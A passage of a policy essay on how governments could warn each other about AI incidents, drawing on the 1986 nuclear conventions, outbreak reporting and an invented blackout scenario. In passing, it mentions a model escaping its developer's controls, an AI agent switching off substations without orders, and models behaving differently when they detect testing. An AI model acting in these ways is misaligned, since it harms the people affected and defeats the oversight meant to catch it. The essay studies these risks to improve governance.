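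In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose eight criteria for deciding when governments should warn each other. The criteria sort incidents into those that need international coordination, those that call for an alert, and those that need no international response. Three events trigger coordination even if no one is yet known to have been hurt: a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model. They based this list on the diseases that states must always report to WHO. None of the eight criteria concerns access to the AI model involved.

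Gomez and colleagues then applied their criteria to ten incidents. Five warranted coordination and two warranted an alert, while the other three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, did not meet the criteria. Harms that build up gradually were difficult to classify. At the peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual images an hour, but no single image would have justified a call to another government. The case met the criteria only because incidents with a shared cause were grouped together. Karson and Koh would exclude slow-onset problems from their channel, which would keep it usable in an emergency but also exclude some serious harms.

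The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, lists 29 criteria for describing an incident in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025). The OECD says countries can adopt this common approach and adapt their responses to their own policies and laws. Two countries that used the framework could compare their reports, but using it would not oblige either to send reports to the other.

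| Arrangement | Who warns whom | What they send | Tie to access or help |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | Each government warns the other | Not public | Not public |
| Karson and Koh | Each government warns the other, voluntarily | Technical facts | Communication only |
| Just Security | National AI safety institutes warn one another | "Incident data" | None known |
| OECD framework | Left to each country | A description based on 29 criteria | None known |

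Other proposals are broader. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that would have to include the United States and China and would require companies to report harm caused by AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the nuclear notification treaty among its precedents.

### Two nuclear treaties

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident two days later, after a Swedish nuclear power station detected the fallout. On 26 September the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted one convention on warning of nuclear accidents and another on providing help when they happen. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) considers how a crisis could lead governments to coordinate on AI too.

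The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) applies when an accident releases, or will probably release, radioactive material that may cross a border and matter for safety in another country. The state responsible must notify the countries at risk and the IAEA "forthwith", giving the nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location of the accident. It must then promptly send the information it has on eight listed subjects, including the facility involved, the assumed or established cause, the characteristics of the release, the weather and the protective measures in place. The state must update this information at intervals and may mark it as confidential.

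An affected country can ask for more information, and the notifying state must respond promptly "as far as is reasonably practicable". The convention gives that country no right to inspect the reactor or take a fuel sample, and it provides no money in return for the warning. A dispute can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice after a year, though a state may opt out of both when it joins.

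IAEA's *Convention on assistance in the case of a nuclear accident* (1986) covers help. A state that needs assistance may ask for it even if the accident happened elsewhere, such as when another country's fallout reaches its territory. Each government it asks must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms. The requesting state normally directs the work on its own territory. Both sides must protect confidential information they obtain through the operation and use it only for the agreed assistance.

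The helper may offer its services free or ask for reimbursement. In choosing, it must consider the nature and origin of the accident, the needs of developing countries, and the needs of countries without nuclear facilities. If it asks for reimbursement for a monitoring team, the requesting state must pay the team's costs promptly once billed, unless the two agree otherwise. The helper can waive or postpone the payment at any time. The requesting state must also normally protect the helper against lawsuits over damage the team causes, except in cases of wilful misconduct by an individual.

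The two conventions are legally separate, each with its own signatures and withdrawal clause, even though governments adopted them on the same day. The notification convention entered into force on 27 October 1986, according to the IAEA, and the assistance convention followed on 26 February 1987. For four months, some states were bound to warn others before the assistance convention took effect. A state can ask for assistance even if it failed to notify, and notifying does not oblige it to accept any.

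They still overlap when a government asks for help, because it should, where practicable, give the helper enough information to judge whether it can provide that help. Similarly, a government that wanted foreign engineers to stop a runaway AI system would have to tell them something about the system. But it would choose to share that information to get help, and could send its warning without sharing it.

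Governments can now easily send these warnings through an IAEA web portal, described in the encyclopedia article *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, but a reluctant government can still choose not to. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel, and no government reported a release. The readings pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant, but Russia denied any accident there. The amounts over Europe were too small to be dangerous, so it is arguable whether any government had a duty to notify. One disputed case is also weak evidence of how the convention usually works.

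In both 1986 and 2017, instruments in neighbouring countries detected radioactive releases that the responsible state had not reported. AI incidents release no particles that other countries could detect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the difficulty of monitoring diffuse, fast-changing software and the lack of international agreement on the risks among the limits of the comparison. The 1986 conventions are therefore better evidence that governments can accept a separate duty to warn than that such a duty would work for AI.

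### From viruses to models

Each thing that a country might share in an outbreak has a rough counterpart in an AI incident.

| Outbreak | AI incident | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Short incident notice | The government may depend on the company at fault for its facts |
| Sequence data | Technical indicators | Indicators describe one episode, while a genome describes the whole virus |
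| Patient records | Logs | The company under suspicion usually writes and stores the logs |
| Testing at a reference laboratory | Supervised model access | The developer keeps the model and can alter it |
| Live isolate | Weights | There may be no other source of the weights |

Technical indicators are traces that let others recognise the same activity, such as the internet addresses an AI agent contacted, the software flaw it used, or the commands it left in a victim's records. Like a virus genome, they help others look for a danger before they have the virus or the agent itself. But the next version of the agent may use a different flaw, and nobody can reconstruct the model from a list of addresses. Publishing an unrepaired flaw may also help criminals, so defenders may need to receive the indicators in confidence before they are made public.

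Logs and patient records both contain private information. A hospital can remove a patient's name and still send useful test results, but logs with the names removed may still contain a customer's business plans or step-by-step instructions for the attack. Doctors can sometimes take another sample from a patient, but deleted logs may be impossible to replace, because the model may not repeat what it did even when given the same prompt.

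In supervised access, foreign experts query the model while the developer keeps control of it. A reference laboratory, by contrast, has its own vial of the pathogen and can repeat a test a year later without asking anyone. The developer could replace the model with a corrected version before the experts arrived, or watch which questions they asked. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Experts would need proof that they were testing the version involved in the incident, and enough privacy to choose their own tests.

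The last pair is the least alike. A country loses leverage over its virus as the outbreak spreads, but the developer of a private model may keep its leverage for years, as long as the weights stay secure on its own computers. If a treaty made warnings wait for a deal on weights, the developer would face no time pressure to settle.

Once weights get out, however, anyone with suitable computers can copy and run them, whereas growing a virus takes a laboratory and living cells. Unlike a virus, the weights are also a commercial product, and a trade secret that may have cost billions of dollars to create. They may also be dangerous in the hands of another government. Open models are the exception, because their developers have already published the weights.

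### When the warning is the thing withheld

Indonesia withheld its virus samples because it wanted vaccines in return. An AI developer usually wants nothing in return for its weights and would rather foreign officials not ask for them. If a notice leads to a request for logs, and the logs lead to a request for the model, the developer can best protect the model by never sending the notice. Its government may also prefer that no notice be sent, since a rival could learn from the logs what the country's best models can do and where they are weak.

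A domestic regime can deliberately link reporting to containment. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have AI companies in the United States promptly notify a government agency, which would then take steps to contain the incident. Somebody has to stop a dangerous system, and a company can reasonably expect its own government to be involved. Between rival countries, the same rule would involve Chinese officials in containing an American model, or American officials in containing a Chinese one, and few companies would volunteer a report that led to that.

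Suppose that a warning costs a government *c* in embarrassment and lost sales, and brings it help and goodwill worth *h*. With probability *a* the warning also leads to foreign access to the model, at a loss of *L*. If the government says nothing, the incident comes out anyway with probability *d*. The government then pays a penalty *P*, and with probability *s* it has to give access as well. Warning pays when

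*h* + *dP* > *c* + (*a* − *ds*)*L*.

As an invented example, let *h* be 1.5, *c* 2, *d* 0.25, *P* 4 and *L* 10. If compulsory access follows half of all incidents that become known, *a* and *s* are both 0.5. The left side is then 2.5 and the right side 5.75, so the government keeps quiet. If neither a warning nor a discovery leads to compulsory access, the right side falls to 2 and the government warns. A large *L* can therefore outweigh all the other terms, and *L* would be very large if the access covered the weights of a leading model.

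Another remedy under the formula is to make *a* equal *ds*. Silence would then offer no protection from access, so fear of access would no longer discourage warnings. That would require a power to demand access without a notice, which the European Commission has over companies but no government has over another.

In outbreak law, separating the duty to warn from the bargain over samples mainly stops a government from withholding a warning until it gets a deal. An AI treaty would also have to ensure that a warning does not open the model to inspection. Drafters could specify that a notice gives no state a right to logs, model access or weights, and that refusing access afterwards does not breach the duty to warn. Governments would have to promise companies not to pass on their logs merely because they had reported, since a company that trusted the treaty but not its own government would still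 keep quiet.

Some of the risk would remain, because the notice itself contains valuable information. A rival who read a truthful notice that an agent had broken into a bank would learn that the model could do it.

Fear of being blamed for an attack would also give governments a reason to warn, one with no close equivalent in public health. *Incident reporting*, a proposal for the United States and China, cautions that either country could mistake a small AI failure for a deliberate attack. If an American company's AI agent shuts down a Chinese port, the American government urgently needs to explain that nobody ordered the shutdown. This need raises *h*, perhaps by more than any offer of technical help.

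### Whether an unchecked notice is worth having

A government that had ordered the attack would send the same explanation, so the Chinese authorities could not tell from the message alone whether it was true. Without access to the logs or the model, they might reasonably ignore it. This is the main objection to separating warnings from access, and it is strongest where the recipient has to decide whether to retaliate.

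It has less force where the recipient only has to take precautions. A port that hears of a faulty agent can disconnect it for a day, which does little harm if the warning is wrong. A network operator can also partly check technical indicators itself, by searching its own records for the addresses in the notice. American health departments likewise began watching for H7N9 before CDC had a sample of it.

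A fixed minimum content would make evasion more visible. The nuclear convention's list is a good model because it asks for information "as then available", so that a government cannot use an unfinished investigation as a reason to wait. For AI, the notice might have to include:

- when the incident began, when the developer noticed it, and whether it is continuing
- the model and version, and the countries where customers use it
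- the known harm, the suspected cause and how certain the developer is
- indicators that others can search for
- the records that exist and the date when the developer would normally delete them

A government can lie on a form. If it leaves a line blank instead, other governments know what to ask, as WHO did after the death in Irkutsk.

The notice should also start a duty to preserve evidence. The developer would keep its logs and a copy of the exact model version, without showing them to anyone. With the notice, it could send a cryptographic hash of the logs, a short code computed from them that would change if even one character were altered. If the developer later agreed to open the logs, inspectors could recompute the hash to check whether anyone had altered them since the notice, but not whether the developer had altered them before it.

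Requiring governments to answer questions by a deadline would add to this, but China and Russia both missed WHO's 24-hour limit. A treaty could discourage late answers by letting the body that receives the notices publish which questions a government had not answered. A government could still meet the deadline with a false answer, however, and if the deadline is very short, it may only acknowledge the question.

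Outside sources may be better at exposing a false notice. In Wuhan and Irkutsk they prompted WHO to ask questions, and in an AI incident the victims often have evidence of their own. A bank whose network an AI agent entered, for example, has records of what the agent did there. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer may see its model helping with a weapon but be unable to see where the harm happens. The companion article *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* makes thresholds for action depend on what data each party has at each stage. The developer and the victim may each be unable to recognise the danger alone, so even an incomplete notice can let them combine what they know.

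Outside evidence is much weaker when an unreleased model escapes its controls inside the developer's own computers. There may be no victim to compare records with, and only employees know what happened, so protecting whistleblowers would help somewhat. A government notified of such an event would mostly have to take the notice on trust, unless the developer later agreed to allow an inspection.

That access could come under a second agreement, modelled on the nuclear assistance convention. The affected country would request it and explain what it needed to find out. The two governments would agree on who could query the model, where and for how long, who would pay, and what the experts could take home. They might choose experts from a third country if neither trusted the other's. The experts could probably answer most questions with logs and supervised access, so weights would rarely need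 to leave the developer's premises.

The weakness of voluntary access is that a developer with something to hide will refuse. Other governments would draw their own conclusions from the refusal and might ban the product. If they banned only products from countries that had sent notices, sending a notice would again put the model at risk. They should therefore base any request for access, and any response to a refusal, on the harm and not on the notice. A country that had kept quiet about the same harm would then face the same request once the harm became known.

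### One blackout under two treaties

Arden, Belmar and Corvia are invented countries. A developer in Arden sells an AI agent that schedules maintenance for power companies in the other two. On 4 May 2027 the agent switches off substations in Belmar, cutting power to 200,000 homes. The developer finds the agent's commands in its logs on 5 May and tells Arden's government on 6 May. It also releases a corrected version without explaining why, so Corvia's power company puts off installing it until June. The developer normally deletes logs after 30 days.

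Under a linked treaty, a notice entitles every affected country to the logs within 14 days and to supervised access to the model within 30. Arden's officials worry about what foreign engineers would learn from the model. They take until 24 May to decide whether the blackout counts as an incident, and send the notice on 25 May. Before they decide, the agent also blacks out a city in Corvia on 14 May. The logs are due on 8 June, but on 3 June the developer deleted the logs from 4 May. Belmar's engineers begin testing the model on 24 June.

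The separated treaty gives Arden 24 hours from when it learns of the incident, so it sends a notice with the minimum content on 7 May. Corvia's power company suspends the agent the next day. The developer has to preserve its logs. Belmar sends questions on 10 May and gets answers on 13 May, within the 72-hour limit. Its engineers then find commands in their own substation records that the notice did not mention, and Belmar asks for access on 24 May. The governments agree on terms on 5 July, and testing begins on 19 July.

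| | Linked treaty | Separated treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 25 May | 7 May |
| Blackout in Corvia | 14 May | Avoided |
| Logs from 4 May | Deleted on 3 June | Preserved |
| Tests of the model | 24 June | 19 July, if Arden agrees |

Under the separated treaty, the warning comes 18 days sooner and the tests come 25 days later than under the linked treaty. A linked treaty could include the same rule for preserving logs, and a notice on 25 May would still have been early enough to save them, so the preserved logs are not an advantage of separation itself.

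The example assumes that Arden would warn late under the linked treaty. If it had instead warned on 7 May, as under the separated treaty, Belmar would have had the logs by 21 May and could have started testing on 6 June, six weeks earlier than that treaty allowed. Corvia would also have avoided its blackout. Linking therefore works better when governments would warn on time anyway, and worse when they would delay to protect a model. Nobody knows how many would delay. But engineers can still learn a good deal from preserved logs in July, whereas a warning on 25 May comes too late to help with a blackout on 14 May.

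Belmar could also get its inspection without putting it in either treaty. It could require every AI developer that sells to its power companies to accept supervised testing after a serious blackout, whoever reported it. Staying silent would then not protect Arden's developer from testing once Belmar had traced the blackout to the developer's agent. However, developers might leave a small country's market rather than accept this requirement, and it would not cover a model that its developer had never sold there.
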